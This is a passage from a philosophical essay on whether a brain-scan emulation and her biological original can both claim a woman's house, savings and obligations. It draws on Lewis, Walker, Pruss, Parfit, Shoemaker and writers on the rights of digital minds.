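Critics object that this makes the number of people in the house last year depend on what a laboratory does tomorrow. If Ana cancels her appointment, one person bought the house. If she has the scan and a thief runs nine more copies ten years from now, eleven people did. Lewis replied that we do not always count by strict identity. Someone who walks across a stretch shared by two roads has crossed one road, and we can likewise count people who share their present stage as one. The dependence on the future is also less strange than it sounds. A piece of tarmac belongs to two roads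 only because they separate farther along, and their separation does not change the tarmac itself.

That seems a fair answer about counting, but it works less well for property. The number of owners hardly matters before the scan, since people who share every thought cannot disagree about selling, but it matters a great deal afterwards. The thief's nine copies could say that they had taken nothing from Ana, because they had co-owned the property since it was bought.

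### "I bought it"

Sider (2018), in *Asymmetric personal identity*, describes a man called Mitty who leads a dull suburban life by day, unaware of the crime-fighting Nighttime Mitty. Sider judges that Nighttime Mitty can truly say "I lived a boring suburban life earlier today", but that Daytime Mitty would be wrong to say "I will fight crime this evening". If so, a claim about one's past can be true when the matching claim about one's future is false, much as Wiley proposes.

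Stage theory, which Sider has also defended, offers a way to understand such claims. For Lewis, a person is the whole series of stages, but on stage theory a person is a single stage. Her statement "I bought it" is true if an earlier stage with the right link to her did the buying. Because the link is not identity, two people can both be linked to the same buyer without being identical to each other. Both Anas can therefore truly say "I bought it".

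Stage theory avoids Lewis's counting problem, because there was only one Ana at any moment before the scan. But it implies that, strictly speaking, a person exists only for a moment, so whoever buys a house no longer exists when it is time to move in. A stage theorist will reply that lawyers who speak of "the same owner" have always meant the link between stages, whether they knew it or not. The dispute is then about which links count. The original can argue that her link to the earlier Ana runs through a living brain while the emulation's runs through a file, and a judge could not decide from stage theory alone whether that difference matters.

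### One play, two copies

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, holds that uploading loses one kind of identity and keeps another. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of it but only one type. The forum post *“Personal Identity and Uploading”, by Mark Walker*, which reproduces long extracts, shows how he uses this against an argument that nobody can branch:

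1. A person's replicas are not numerically identical with one another.
2. Preserving personal identity requires preserving numerical identity.
3. So the replicas cannot all preserve that person's identity.

Walker thinks the argument uses "identical" ambiguously. If it means the same token, premise 2 assumes what is in dispute. If it means the same type, premise 1 is false, because faithful replicas share a type. *Hamlet* survives the loss of Shakespeare's manuscript as long as a good copy exists, and two copies are not two plays. Likewise, both Anas would be tokens of one person-type.

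Walker adds that a ban on branching amounts to a body theory. If a machine destroyed his body and made three replicas, then under the ban at most one of them could be him, and picking one would be arbitrary. But a follower of Nozick can say that none of the three is Walker and still hold that a single replica would have been. That view may be strange, but it is not a body theory, because it allows Walker to survive the destruction of his body.

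Another of Walker's stories is closer to Ana's dispute. Aliens have secretly rebuilt everybody's body from new matter every night, to protect us from radiation. If people found out, hardly anyone would refuse to look after her children, or give up her driving licence and degree, because they belonged to somebody who died yesterday. The story is good evidence that people would not treat a change of body as the end of their rights and duties. It does not show that two people can hold the same rights at once, because the aliens leave each person with only one body.

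The obvious objection to branching is that one person cannot be in two places. Lewis's account and stage theory avoid it because they count two people after the scan. On Walker's account, the type is in two places only in the sense that *Hamlet* is in two libraries. The usual argument that the two Anas are distinct is that they have contradictory properties at the same time, such as one being asleep while the other is awake. Demarest (2016), in *Fission May Kill You (But Not for the Reasons You Thought)*, argues that such contradictions are neither necessary nor sufficient for two descendants to be distinct. For example, a time traveller who visits her younger self could be asleep and awake at the same moment and still be one person. If Demarest is right, this removes one reason for counting two Anas without giving a reason to count only one.

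Walker's account makes a person an unusual kind of thing, an abstract object. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, and that there could then be as many instances of someone as there are copies of a book. The leading theories of personal identity instead treat the mind as a particular thing. An abstract object cannot sign a deed or sleep in a house, but its tokens can, just as a symphony makes no sound until an orchestra plays it.

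Who can speak for the owner of Ana's house depends on whether the type or a token bought it. If the type did, both women can. If a token did, the seller dealt with the biological one, and the emulation has the weaker case. Bernard Williams's distinction between one opera and its many performances favours the view that a token bought the house, since a deed of sale names a particular buyer.

The type may not last long, either. Wiley, who also uses the distinction, says that the two tokens become different types as soon as their experiences differ, which for Ana would be the same afternoon. A defender of Walker could broaden the type. If Ana at twenty and Ana at fifty are the same type despite all she has learned and forgotten, the type might include both women for years. The defender would then have to say when it stops including both. Kochnev's *Punish no clone* (2023) discusses the type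 and token theory's difficulties with artworks and people that exist over time, and looks to Parfit for an alternative.

### Pruss's sealed envelope

Pruss's *Identity and the Copying of Minds* (2006) argues against the psychological theories on which the emulation's claim depends. Suppose a machine can read the brains of two people, A and B, as strings of ones and zeros. It takes one digit from each brain at a time, destroys what it has read, and writes one digit into a third brain. If the two digits agree, it writes that digit. If they differ, it opens an envelope containing either an X, for "copy A", or a Y, for "copy B".

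On a psychological theory, A wakes up in the third brain if the envelope contains an X, and B does if it contains a Y. If the two brains are in exactly the same state, the digits always agree, so the machine never opens the envelope. The theory still implies that the envelope's contents determine whether A or B wakes up. Pruss finds this absurd and concludes that the theory is false.

Two living brains could match like this only by an extraordinary coincidence, but a laboratory could easily start two emulations from one file and pause them before their experiences differed. In a similar example from Pruss, backup software finds that two stored brains are identical and keeps only one, with a note to duplicate it later. If somebody then restores both, it is unclear which is which.

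A branching theorist can say that both A and B wake up, since if one person can continue as two, perhaps two can continue as one. Pruss considers and rejects a reply of this kind. If the envelope contains an X, any change to A's brain would have shown up in the third brain, but a change to B's would not. The person who wakes up is therefore a copy of A who only happens to match B. That match does not mean B survives, just as a condemned man would not expect to survive merely because he had an exact twin on another planet.

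Walker's account seems to handle the case better, because A and B are tokens of one type and it doesn't need to choose between them. But if matching were enough, a stranger whose brain happened to match Ana's would own her house. To exclude the stranger, Walker would also have to require the right kind of cause, and then Pruss can ask again whether A or B was the cause.

Pruss admits that he is not entirely convinced by his own argument. The argument also doesn't affect psychological theories that require memories to pass through a single brain, but the emulation can't rely on those theories because her memories came through a scanner. Still, the argument seems to do only limited damage to her claim, since nobody disputes whose brain she came from and a court would not need to open any envelopes.

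### Guilt after duplication

Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature*, gives a moral reason for allowing people to branch. Technology might one day duplicate people, either by emulating their psychology on a computer or by using tiny robots to copy their bodies molecule for molecule. Many philosophers, perhaps most, would deny that one person had then become two. Walker argues that any theory of identity that rules this out is deeply problematic, especially for criminal punishment. He rejects Lewis's account and relies on types and tokens instead. The reasoning might go as follows:

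1. A person deserves punishment for a crime only if she is the person who committed it. (This is the weak point.)
2. If nobody can branch, a criminal who duplicates herself leaves behind at least one person who remembers planning the crime but whom nobody may punish for it.
3. That result is unacceptable.
4. So a theory of identity should let people branch.

The result is worse on some theories than on others. If Ana had robbed a bank the day before her scan, an animalist would send the original to prison and let the emulation go. On a psychological theory that forbids branching, neither woman is Ana, so both would go free.

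Walker's 2011 paper includes a thought experiment aimed at animalists and others who tie personal identity to the body. McCoy and Hatfield have invented a replicating machine, and each wants to kill the other. McCoy thinks that people survive replication, and Hatfield thinks they do not. If the law adopts Hatfield's view, McCoy can murder him and step into the machine. Courts must then record a murder followed by a suicide, and release the replica as somebody who came into existence after the crime. If the law adopts McCoy's view, McCoy knows he will face trial, and Hatfield still won't use the machine because he regards it as suicide. Walker concludes only that if the metaphysical arguments are evenly balanced, society may adopt the rule that works better.

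A legislature might get the same benefit without taking a view on identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* presents premise 1 as seeming true to most of us, but Nekhaev (2023), in *Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?*, denies it. He raises metaphysical objections to Walker's abstract persons and builds an alternative on agency law, the rules about when one person is legally responsible for what another did on her behalf. On his approach, a guilty person need not be identical with the person who did the deed. A court could then convict McCoy's replica without deciding whether he is McCoy, and the moral argument for branching would be much weaker.

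Branching also raises a problem about punishment. Pummer's *Does Division Multiply Desert?* sets out the common belief that people who culpably do something very wrong deserve punishment for it. If both Anas deserve punishment for the robbery, and it carries ten years, the state will impose twenty years of prison for one robbery. That may be excessive, but two people can each serve a full sentence, whereas they cannot each have the whole of one house.

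### Two full titles to one house

Suppose the case for branching succeeds and each woman can truly say that she bought the house. Full title normally includes the right to live in the house, sell it and keep other people out. If both women have full title, each may lock the other out, and no court can enforce both rights. Each can also claim Ana's whole net worth of 320,000, so their claims total 640,000, twice what there is to divide.

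If the original and the emulation have equal standing, the original cannot argue that she should get more because she alone is Ana. But equal standing does not mean that each should get half. Tossing a coin for the whole estate would also treat the two women alike. A judge might give the original the house because she needs a bed and the emulation does not, without implying that the emulation is any less Ana. The emulation's advocates need a further rule to get from equal standing to a particular division.

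Wiley more or less concedes this. He writes that if an operator splits someone who never wanted to branch, the result is "a matter for the lawyers, not the philosophers". Lewis's account would give the lawyers the most familiar starting point, because courts already deal with people who bought a house together. But co-buyers have often agreed on their shares, or can show how much each of them put in. The two Anas never made an agreement about shares, and they paid for the house out of the same salary.

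## The case that entitlements should not follow identity

The advocates for the two women disagree about which of them is Ana, but both sides expect the answer to help decide who gets the house. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit thought identity matters much less than people suppose. If he was right, a judge could leave open which woman is Ana and ask how each is connected to the woman who bought the house.

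### How could a second success be a failure?

In the article *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit borrows the standard case of fission, in which each half of a divided brain goes into a new body, from the philosopher David Wiggins. With Ana as the patient, the argument runs as follows:

1. Ana would survive if surgeons moved her whole brain into another body and it worked there. (An animalist will deny this.)
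2. People have lived on after losing half of their brain.
3. So Ana would survive if the surgeons transplanted one half successfully and destroyed the other.
4. If they transplant both halves successfully, her relation to each of the two people is the same as it would have been to one of them alone.
5. So each relation contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. A second success cannot turn the first into a failure.
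6. Ana cannot be identical with both people, and nothing makes her one of them rather than the other.
7. So identity is not what matters in survival.

The argument for branching also began with patients who live with half a brain, but its conclusion was that both people continue Ana with equal standing. Parfit is willing to say that neither is Ana, because he thinks she loses almost nothing if that is true. Anyone who regarded the operation as death would be like a man who refused a drug that doubled his remaining years because he thought it would kill him. Ana gets the extra years too, but they run concurrently.

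Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls what matters Relation R. It consists of psychological connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, which overlap to form the chains of continuity. He then writes personal identity (PI) as a sum:

PI = R + U

U, or uniqueness, means that R holds between one person now and only one person later. When Ana divides, R holds between her and two people, so U fails, and PI fails with it. But U concerns only whether somebody else exists, so its failure changes nothing between Ana and either of the two people. Parfit concludes that most of the value of identity comes from R. He allows that losing U could make division slightly worse or slightly better. If the two resulting people both want to write the same book, it will be pointless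 for both to write it, but someone who longs to be both a novelist and a philosopher could have both careers by dividing.

On Nozick's theory, a rival could end Ana's existence without anyone noticing. On Parfit's, a rival can still deprive her of the name, but the name matters little. Parfit compares such cases to the French Socialist Party's split in 1881. A historian could know everything that happened without deciding whether the old party had ended or had become one of the two new ones. In his 1971 article, Parfit allows that we might settle such a question about a person "for the sake of neatness".

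Lewis tried to keep identity and Relation R together by counting two people from the beginning, which Parfit thought distorted the concept of a person. Someone who believes in souls can also resist the argument, since Ana's soul might go with only one half of her brain, but Parfit thinks the evidence is against this. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, is more cautious. He suggests that a future science of consciousness might give us a reason to say that a person can have only one successor, just as biology revealed a further fact about fatherhood. Before anyone knew about DNA, a reasonable person might have said that being a child's father was nothing more than acting as the father and being accepted as one. Many societies now give the biological fact legal weight. Nobody has found such a fact about successors, so a court would have to decide Ana's case without it.

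### The first day and afterwards

The emulation gets no part of Ana's brain, so she has Relation R to pre-scan Ana only if a scanner and a computer are the right kind of cause. Parfit holds that any cause will do. If artificial eyes gave blind people the same sensations and true beliefs as ordinary sight, it would be odd to reject the eyes because they produce sight in a different way. He thinks it is reasonable to have a mild preference for keeping the same brain, but not a strong one, just as one might mildly prefer one's original wedding ring to an exact duplicate.

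On the first day, the two women stand in nearly the same relation to pre-scan Ana. The emulation probably lacks the last moments before the scan. Parfit says that full connectedness requires a body sufficiently like the old one, so an emulation with a poor virtual body, or none, would start a little behind. For example, she might remember wanting to dig a pond in the garden but be unable to do it without hands. Five years later, the original may have changed her job, her politics and her friends while the emulation has stayed much as Ana was, or the reverse. We therefore cannot tell in advance which woman will have the stronger Relation R to pre-scan Ana, unless the laboratory made a flawed emulation or somebody altered her.

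Parfit discusses a case much like Ana's. A scanner copies him without destroying him but damages his heart, so that he has only a few days to live. His replica on Mars promises to carry on his life. The replica is continuous with him as he was that morning, before the scan, but not as he is now. Parfit compares this to taking a sleeping pill that wipes out memories of the half hour before sleep. A man who makes a decision in that half hour has to leave himself a letter about it, but nobody thinks that he dies when he falls asleep. Parfit concludes that his relation to the replica contains almost everything that matters, though he admits that this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. If the replica had been living separately for forty years, the relation would be much weaker, but still better than ordinary death. Parfit can therefore say that a dying original's consolation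 fades gradually as the overlap grows longer, and he does not need the cut-off that troubled Nozick.

Many people would rather keep their own brain. Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, discuss two cases from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. In one, a soldier chosen for a fatal mission can decide, before a replica is made, which of the two will go. McMahan expects most people to send the replica. In the other, a missile is about to destroy the Pentagon, and a worker there just has time to have a replica made in Alaska. Most people think leaving a replica is better than leaving none. Iglesias and colleagues suggest that we may have most reason to care about a future person who has our brain, and somewhat less reason to care about a conscious person who has only our psychology. They add that both relations come in degrees, so a strong link of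 one kind might outweigh a weak link of the other.

This is some evidence that the original has a better link to pre-scan Ana, at least from pre-scan Ana's point of view. But the soldier's preference is about whose future a person would choose to protect as her own. Once the replica exists, he has as much reason as the soldier to object to dying. A judge dividing Ana's savings is not choosing which person to wake up as, so the soldier's preference gives the judge little reason to favour the original.

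### What could give each woman a claim

Ana may have good reason to care how both women live, even if they don't both have a right to her kitchen. To argue from survival to property, one has to establish what gives anyone a right to a thing, and then check whether each woman meets that condition.

| Ground | The original | The emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired the thing | Has the hand and brain that signed the deed | Remembers signing, which counts only if acquisition follows psychological links |
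| Formed plans around it | Yes | Yes, the same plans, though she may be unable to carry some of them out |
| Needs it | Needs shelter and food | Needs computing power and maintenance, so money more than a house |
| Made the promise or did the work | Yes | Remembers doing so, and has the intentions and values behind it |

The two women are most alike in their plans, but planning to live in a house does not give anyone title to it. Parfit points out that someone about to divide could intend one successor to roam the world and the other to stay at home, and both would wake up with those intentions. If Ana meant to grow old in the house, both women now mean to. But a tenant can also hope to stay in a flat for ever without owning it.

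Need doesn't depend on the past, so a court can assess it without a theory of identity. But a homeless stranger may need the house more than either woman. Need can help divide Ana's things between the two women only after some other criterion has excluded everyone else.

Claims based on promises and work do depend on the past. If Ana had finished a month's work the day before the scan and her employer had not yet paid her, both women would remember doing the work. Whether both earned the wage depends on what makes a past action someone's own, as does whether both acquired the house.

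### Different concerns, different relations

The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks it is a mistake to look for one relation behind all such claims. In *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns*, Shoemaker (2007) objected to four assumptions philosophers make when connecting identity with matters such as responsibility and compensation. In *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism*, Shoemaker (2016) argues that each of these matters depends on what he calls ownership, meaning whatever makes an action, a burden or an experience a person's own. Ownership can hold without identity, and what it consists of varies by case.

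Shoemaker thinks responsibility for an act depends on whether the values and intentions that produced it survive. Someone who lost most of her memories to a blow on the head could still be responsible for an earlier theft if the values behind it remained. The emulation has the values and intentions behind what Ana did, so she shares responsibility for it.

Compensation is more complicated, because who should receive it depends on the injury. Suppose someone breaks Johann's wrist, and Johann then acquires a wholly different psychology and calls himself Sebastian. If the culprit mends the wrist, Shoemaker says, that counts as compensation even though Johann's psychology is gone, because the injured animal is still there. But if the injury was traumatic flashbacks, and surgeons have moved the relevant part of the brain into another body, the person to treat is the one who now has the flashbacks.

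Suppose a driver hit Ana a year before the scan, injuring her back and leaving her with nightmares. On this approach, only the original has a claim for the back injury, because the emulation has no back, but both have a claim for the nightmares. A court could decide this without deciding which of them is Ana. The driver might object that he should not have to pay for a second sufferer whom Ana chose to create, but courts are used to settling disputes about causation like this one.

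The emulation's claim to property is harder to support. Shoemaker observes that if a brain injury completely changes a woman's psychology, people still treat her as the owner of her car, so in practice ownership seems to follow the living body. He also reports an example from Eric Olson, an animalist, that suggests otherwise. A prince dies in an operation, and technicians later build a replica of him and put his preserved cerebrum in it. Olson thinks the replica is numerically a different person, but expects everyone to treat him as the prince and let him use the prince's bank account. So an animalist can deny that access to a bank account follows the animal.

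However, each example has only one claimant. The injured woman has no rival for her car, and the prince is dead. At most, the examples suggest that either the body or the psychology can be enough when nobody else has a claim. Neither shows whether the original, which has both, is entitled to more than the emulation, which has only the psychology.

Shoemaker's "ownership" also differs from legal ownership of property. He argues that five people who rob a bank together can each be fully responsible for the robbery, because responsibility does not have to add up to one. Shares in a house must add up to one, so even if the purchase belongs to both women in his sense, a further rule is needed to determine each woman's share.

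### When copies live the same life

So far each woman has counted as one claimant, but some people doubt that copies should always count separately. Kent imagines Alice, who is 21 and dying of a disease that has spared her brain. Technicians can scan it and run the rest of her life on computers sealed off from the outside world. They can either run that life N times or run N different people once each. The programs are deterministic, so every Alice thinks the same thoughts at the same point in her life, and none knows about the others.

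Kent names two intuitions about the value of copied lives. "Replication inferiority" is the view that N Alices are worth less than N different people. "Replication futility" is the stronger view that N Alices are worth no more than one. Kent finds it hard to escape the first, and mentions fairness as a possible reason, since Alice would get N lives while other people got none. He extends both ideas to lives that are almost the same. If an exact copy adds nothing, a copy who once sees a slightly different shade of red can hardly add a whole life's worth of value. He also thinks Parfit leaned towards futility, because Parfit rated division about as good as ordinary survival even though it doubles the years to be lived.

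The original would be misusing this idea if she argued that nobody owes the emulation much because the emulation's life adds little. Kent's copies share every experience to the end, whereas the two Anas differ by the first afternoon. The argument would also apply equally to the original, since neither of two matching lives is more redundant than the other. And Kent asks which lives are worth creating, not what we owe to people who already exist. He suggests treating any two people alive today as far too different for replication to matter, and warns that arguments to the contrary could be "lightly coded attempts to dehumanize" some group.

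His question does bear on the thief who runs nine more emulations of Ana. If the thief kept them in sealed, identical worlds, replication futility would imply that the nine lives together were worth no more than one, so nine shares of her savings would look excessive. If he let them out, they would soon differ and their claims would be much stronger. Kent asks for a measure of how different two lives must be before both count in full, but does not have one.

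### Owing what someone else promised

Many philosophers think this approach fails because nobody can deserve, owe or be owed anything for what another person did. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, whom Parfit quotes, called personal identity "the foundation of all rights and obligations, and of all accountableness". If Reid was right, remembering signing the loan and earning the salary does not make the emulation liable for the debt or entitled to the money unless she is the woman who did those things.

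Parfit does not claim to refute this. Reid thought of identity as a deep fact beyond any bodily or psychological links. Someone who believes that only such a fact could support desert, and that no such fact exists, should conclude that nobody deserves anything, including people who have never been scanned. Parfit considers that conclusion defensible, but he finds it equally defensible that psychological continuity is enough for desert. He says the same about promises. Parfit had already said in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that his view of identity makes certain moral claims more plausible but does not entail them.

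So the objection helps the original only if she can show that she alone is Ana, as animalists believe. She would then keep the house, the wages and every promise made to Ana, and the emulation could make claims based only on need. If neither woman is Ana, as Parfit prefers to say, then under Reid's principle nobody would owe the 80,000 loan, and it is hard to believe that Ana could clear her debts by having a scan.

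Parfit's position is weakest on compensation. Shoemaker reports that Parfit thought it "clearly true" that compensation presupposes identity. If it does, and if neither woman is Ana, the driver owes the original nothing, though she still has the bad back. Shoemaker's account seems better here. Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, defends the opposite view, that any account of our identity over time has ethical implications. Gurba could be right even if identity doesn't settle who gets a particular house.

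Promises made to Ana are easier to deal with than promises she made. Parfit notes that one person can promise to help another "and all of your later selves". If Ana's sister had promised her this, she would owe help to both women. It is less clear that Ana could bind her own later selves, though Parfit suggests in his 1973 essay that they might inherit her commitments, as some people think children inherit their parents'.

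Someone who made a promise to Ana before the scan may also wonder who can release them from it. Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to do so even if he later asks. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she may reasonably feel that she is bound to the young man she married and that the older one cannot release her. Suppose that Ana's sister promised her before the scan to keep half of the savings for the emulation, whatever the original might say later. The sister could reasonably think that the original alone cannot release her, because the emulation is just as closely connected to the woman she made the promise to.

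### Degrees and the land register

Psychological connectedness also creates a practical problem for courts, because it comes in degrees and a register either lists someone as an owner or does not. Woike and colleagues point out that criminal law, property, credit and insurance all depend on tracking persons over time.

Parfit accepts that the punishment a person deserves can be a matter of degree. If a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize confesses at ninety that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty, Parfit thinks he may no longer deserve punishment. He sees this as one reason many countries set time limits on prosecution. Those limits also show that the law can turn a gradual change into a yes-or-no decision by choosing a cutoff date.

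Degrees work much worse for property. Imagine that psychologists could score connectedness from 0 to 1, which nobody can do, and that a court divided Ana's net worth of 320,000 in proportion to the scores. If the original scored 0.9 and the emulation 0.7, the original would get 180,000 and the emulation 140,000. If both scored 0.8 a year later, the original would have to hand over 20,000 because her character had changed. The rule would be absurd even without a scan, because people would gradually lose their houses as they aged and became less like the people who bought them. Keeping a house for forty years therefore doesn't depend on how strongly the owner is connected to the person who bought it.

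The emulation's advocates could answer that a court should apply Relation R only once, on the day of the scan, to decide who succeeds to Ana's claims, and follow ordinary property law from then on. On that day both women are connected to pre-scan Ana closely enough to meet any sensible threshold. The original will reply that she did not die, and that a scan does not pass property on. Parfit would say that whether Ana died that morning is an empty question, so the court would still have to decide whether a scan should pass property on.

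## What the emulation is owed if the original keeps everything

Suppose a court rules that a brain scan does not transfer property. Ana, the original, keeps her house and savings and goes on paying her loan, while her emulation has her memories but no money. Someone may still owe the emulation something. A middle position treats the emulation as a new person, with the same basic rights as anyone else but no share in what Ana had.

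### Equal status and title to a house

A being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that some ways of treating it are wrong for its own sake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, take this definition from the philosopher Frances Kamm and propose two principles for artificial minds:

- **Substrate Non-Discrimination.** If two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, and differ only in the material that their minds run on, they have the same moral status.
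- **Ontogeny Non-Discrimination.** The same holds if they differ only in how they came into existence.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare rejecting the first principle to racism, because they think whether a being is made of silicon or carbon matters no more in itself than skin colour. People already accept something like the second principle for human beings. Even opponents of human cloning generally agree that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby.

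The original can accept both principles and still keep the house. Twin sisters have the same moral status even if one owns a house and the other rents a flat, because ownership depends on events such as a purchase. The principles rule out only the argument that the emulation matters less because she runs on a computer or began in a laboratory.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) restates the principles and mentions two possible exceptions. Mary Ann Warren holds that a being with limited capacities can gain status from its relationships, as babies and pets do. Shelly Kagan holds that a severely cognitively disabled human being has a higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because the process that created her could easily have given her typical human faculties. Neither exception would lower the status of a faithful emulation. Kagan's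 might raise the status of a botched one, who could easily have had all of Ana's abilities.

Bostrom and Shulman add that equals need not be treated the same. A doctor may give a scarce treatment to the younger of two patients because she will benefit more. *Artificial Persons* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from John Rawls's political philosophy. It argues that AI systems could in principle be persons without being sentient, but that their claims would differ substantially from ours because their capacities do. So a judge who gives a bedroom to the original and computing time to the emulation is not necessarily ranking one above the other.

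But these principles are not enough to support the middle position, because they do not imply that the emulation is a new person. Bostrom and Shulman themselves think that a person can survive by being emulated. They also suggest that closely related AI instances might share rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or a reputation.

### A right to life without property

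One of the legal systems Sandberg imagined gives copies a right to life but no right to property. This could mean that the emulation has no claim to Ana's things but can earn and own things herself, which is the middle position. It could also mean that she cannot own anything. Then she could not pay for the computer she runs on, and her right to life would depend on whoever did.

There are precedents for letting a being have some rights but no property. Longreads' *To Whom Does the World Belong* (2024) gives the example of a crested macaque, which has a right not to be treated cruelly but cannot own anything. Roman slaves are a closer comparison. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the *peculium*, which let a slave do more than act as the master's agent while still lacking legal personality. The *peculium* is a bad model for a conscious woman who understands ownership as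 well as the original does, though some legal scholars see it as a model for AI.

Muzyka (2013), in *The Right to be Uploaded*, considers giving uploads a legal status with some human rights but no personhood. The law would forbid harmful alterations and allow disposal only in specified circumstances, much as it does for livestock. Muzyka compares such an upload to the Roman "talking instrument", a term for a slave.

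The forum post *Personhood for digital minds is good* proposes nearly the reverse, which is to give digital minds market rights and legal liability and leave their moral status as a private question. The emulation could then rent her own server, but the proposal would not by itself stop anyone from deleting her. She needs both kinds of protection. Other people also benefit if she owns assets. Chesterman points out that making an electronic person liable for damages is an empty formality if it has no assets, and the same would be true of an emulation who injured someone.

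### What a maker might owe her

A stranger owes the emulation respect for her basic rights, but whoever made her may owe more. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that people who created an AI with human-like reason and feeling would owe it more than they owe human strangers, much as parents have special duties to their children. For this reason, they accept the substrate principle in a footnote, but possibly not the ontogeny one. Here the emulation's different origin benefits her, because it gives her an extra claim on her creator.

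Such duties might include:

- **Hardware and running costs.** A parent feeds a child until she can support herself. The emulation stops if nobody pays for computing power.
- **A legal name.** Without one she can hardly open a bank account or sign a contract.
- **A starting sum.** This would support her until she found work.
- **Protection from deletion.** The laboratory must not erase her when the experiment ends.

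The starting sum depends on what the emulation needs, unlike an inheritance, which would depend on what Ana owned. Suppose the emulation costs 10,000 a year to run and takes three years to start earning her own keep. Her maker owes her 30,000, whereas an equal share of Ana's net worth would be 160,000. If Ana had been penniless, the maker would still owe 30,000, although an equal share would be nothing.

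A right not to be deleted would also leave the emulation open to being suspended. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that if some AI systems became natural persons with a right to continued existence under American law, that right might rule out permanent deletion, but the law could still suspend a dangerous system if someone stored its state. The emulation isn't dangerous, but a laboratory that wanted to save money could still pause her and say that it hadn't deleted her. If it restarted her ten years later, she would still have all her memories but would have missed ten years of her child's life. A maker who owes her a life therefore has to keep her running, or at least not pause her without her consent.

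### Where the comparison with parents fails

Unlike a newborn, who has nothing to miss, the emulation wakes as an adult who remembers saving for the house. A new name and 30,000 may seem to her like poor compensation for losing it. Bostrom and Shulman hold that makers should design and treat minds capable of judging so that they are likely to approve of having been created. The emulation can make that judgment from her first day, and she may well disapprove.

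The laboratory could try to prevent this by removing her memories of the house before starting her, but that would make her a less faithful emulation. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that consent offers little protection when somebody has engineered it.

The original's advocates can point out that the emulation also starts with far more than a baby does. She has Ana's education and professional skills without having attended school, so she may need help for a few months rather than eighteen years. The emulation will dispute that she gained these skills without schooling, because she remembers attending school.

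On the middle position, that memory is accurate about what happened but wrong about who it happened to, and a sincere mistake doesn't make anyone the owner of a house. But her distress is real and her maker could have predicted it, so a court could compensate her for it without accepting that the house was ever hers. This seems to be the middle position's best answer, but it also increases the compensation she is owed, since losing a spouse, a child and a home in one afternoon is a serious injury.

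### Who made her?

Bostrom and Shulman say an AI's creators include both its original developer and whoever causes a particular instance to exist. In Ana's case, at least three parties might qualify.

Pre-scan Ana ordered the scan, so her duties to the emulation could have started before it existed. According to *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, a list on Bostrom's website, people have a moral reason to avoid doing something now that will harm someone who does not exist yet. If the original is Ana, as the middle position assumes, she has to pay the emulation. She cannot keep the savings on the grounds that she is Ana and then disown what Ana did at the laboratory.

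The scanning company built the equipment and started the program. If the emulation is a new person, a waiver in the consent form cannot bind her, because she did not sign it, even though she remembers doing so. The company might argue that she agreed to everything, but then it must also treat her as Ana when she asks for the house.

If someone steals the scan and runs it, the thief is the maker, and the original has done nothing to incur a parent's duties. Thieves are often hard to find or unable to pay, so the emulation might also have a claim against a company that stored the file carelessly. If Ana and the company both chose to create the emulation, a court could hold each of them liable for the whole cost and let them divide it between themselves, so that the emulation would not have to wait for computing power while they argued.

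### Muzyka's three arrangements

Muzyka also discusses what the law should do when an emulation and its original coexist. The first arrangement is to pause the emulation, hide it somewhere safe and start it after the original dies. This avoids a dispute only if nobody has yet run the emulation. If the emulation is already awake, pausing her until the original dies could deprive her of decades with everyone she loves. A later article, *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (2014), covers the legal implications of personhood for AI systems and emulations.

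Under the second arrangement, the original acts as the upload's guardian for three to five years and countersigns most of its decisions. Muzyka points out a flaw in this arrangement, which is that if someone uploads a five-year-old, the upload could become a legal adult while the original child is only ten. In Ana's case the emulation is already an adult, and the problem is instead that her guardian would be the person with the most to lose if she hired a lawyer.

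The third arrangement, Muzyka's, is the closest to the middle position. The law treats the upload as a fully grown descendant, with its own first name and the original's surname. It is an adult from the start and responsible for its own actions, but it does not share the original's copyrights, patents or seats on company boards. Muzyka would also let uploads work, invest, marry and have children. This seems the best of the three for Ana's case, but "descendant" is a misleading word for someone who remembers being the ancestor. The arrangement also has no rule for who pays for the emulation's first month, so it would need the maker's duties as well.

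### Should a copyable being be a person at all?

Some recent writers on AI would object that the middle position gives the emulation too much. In *AIs are not people*, Belrose (2026) argues that software can never have consciousness or moral status, because people can copy it, reset it and restore it from a backup, whereas each living organism is unique and changes irreversibly. This argument would also apply to emulations.

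The claim about consciousness contradicts an assumption of this dispute. If being copyable were enough to remove moral status, the original would lose hers too, because the laboratory has just copied her. Belrose could correctly reply that nobody can reset the original's living brain. But having a backup does not make it harmless to hurt the emulation now.

Schwitzgebel and Garza think that duplication might affect how bad a death is. If one being splits into five and one of the five dies ten minutes later, that death seems less tragic than the death of someone unique. But they find no general reason to value duplicable lives less, and the example becomes less relevant to the emulation the longer it lives.

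Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, make a more careful case against personhood for AI. They distinguish natural persons, who deserve their rights for their own sake, from juristic persons such as companies, which have rights for practical reasons. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A natural person must have a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes good and bad experiences.
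2. The architecture of current artificial neural networks makes it unlikely that they are conscious.
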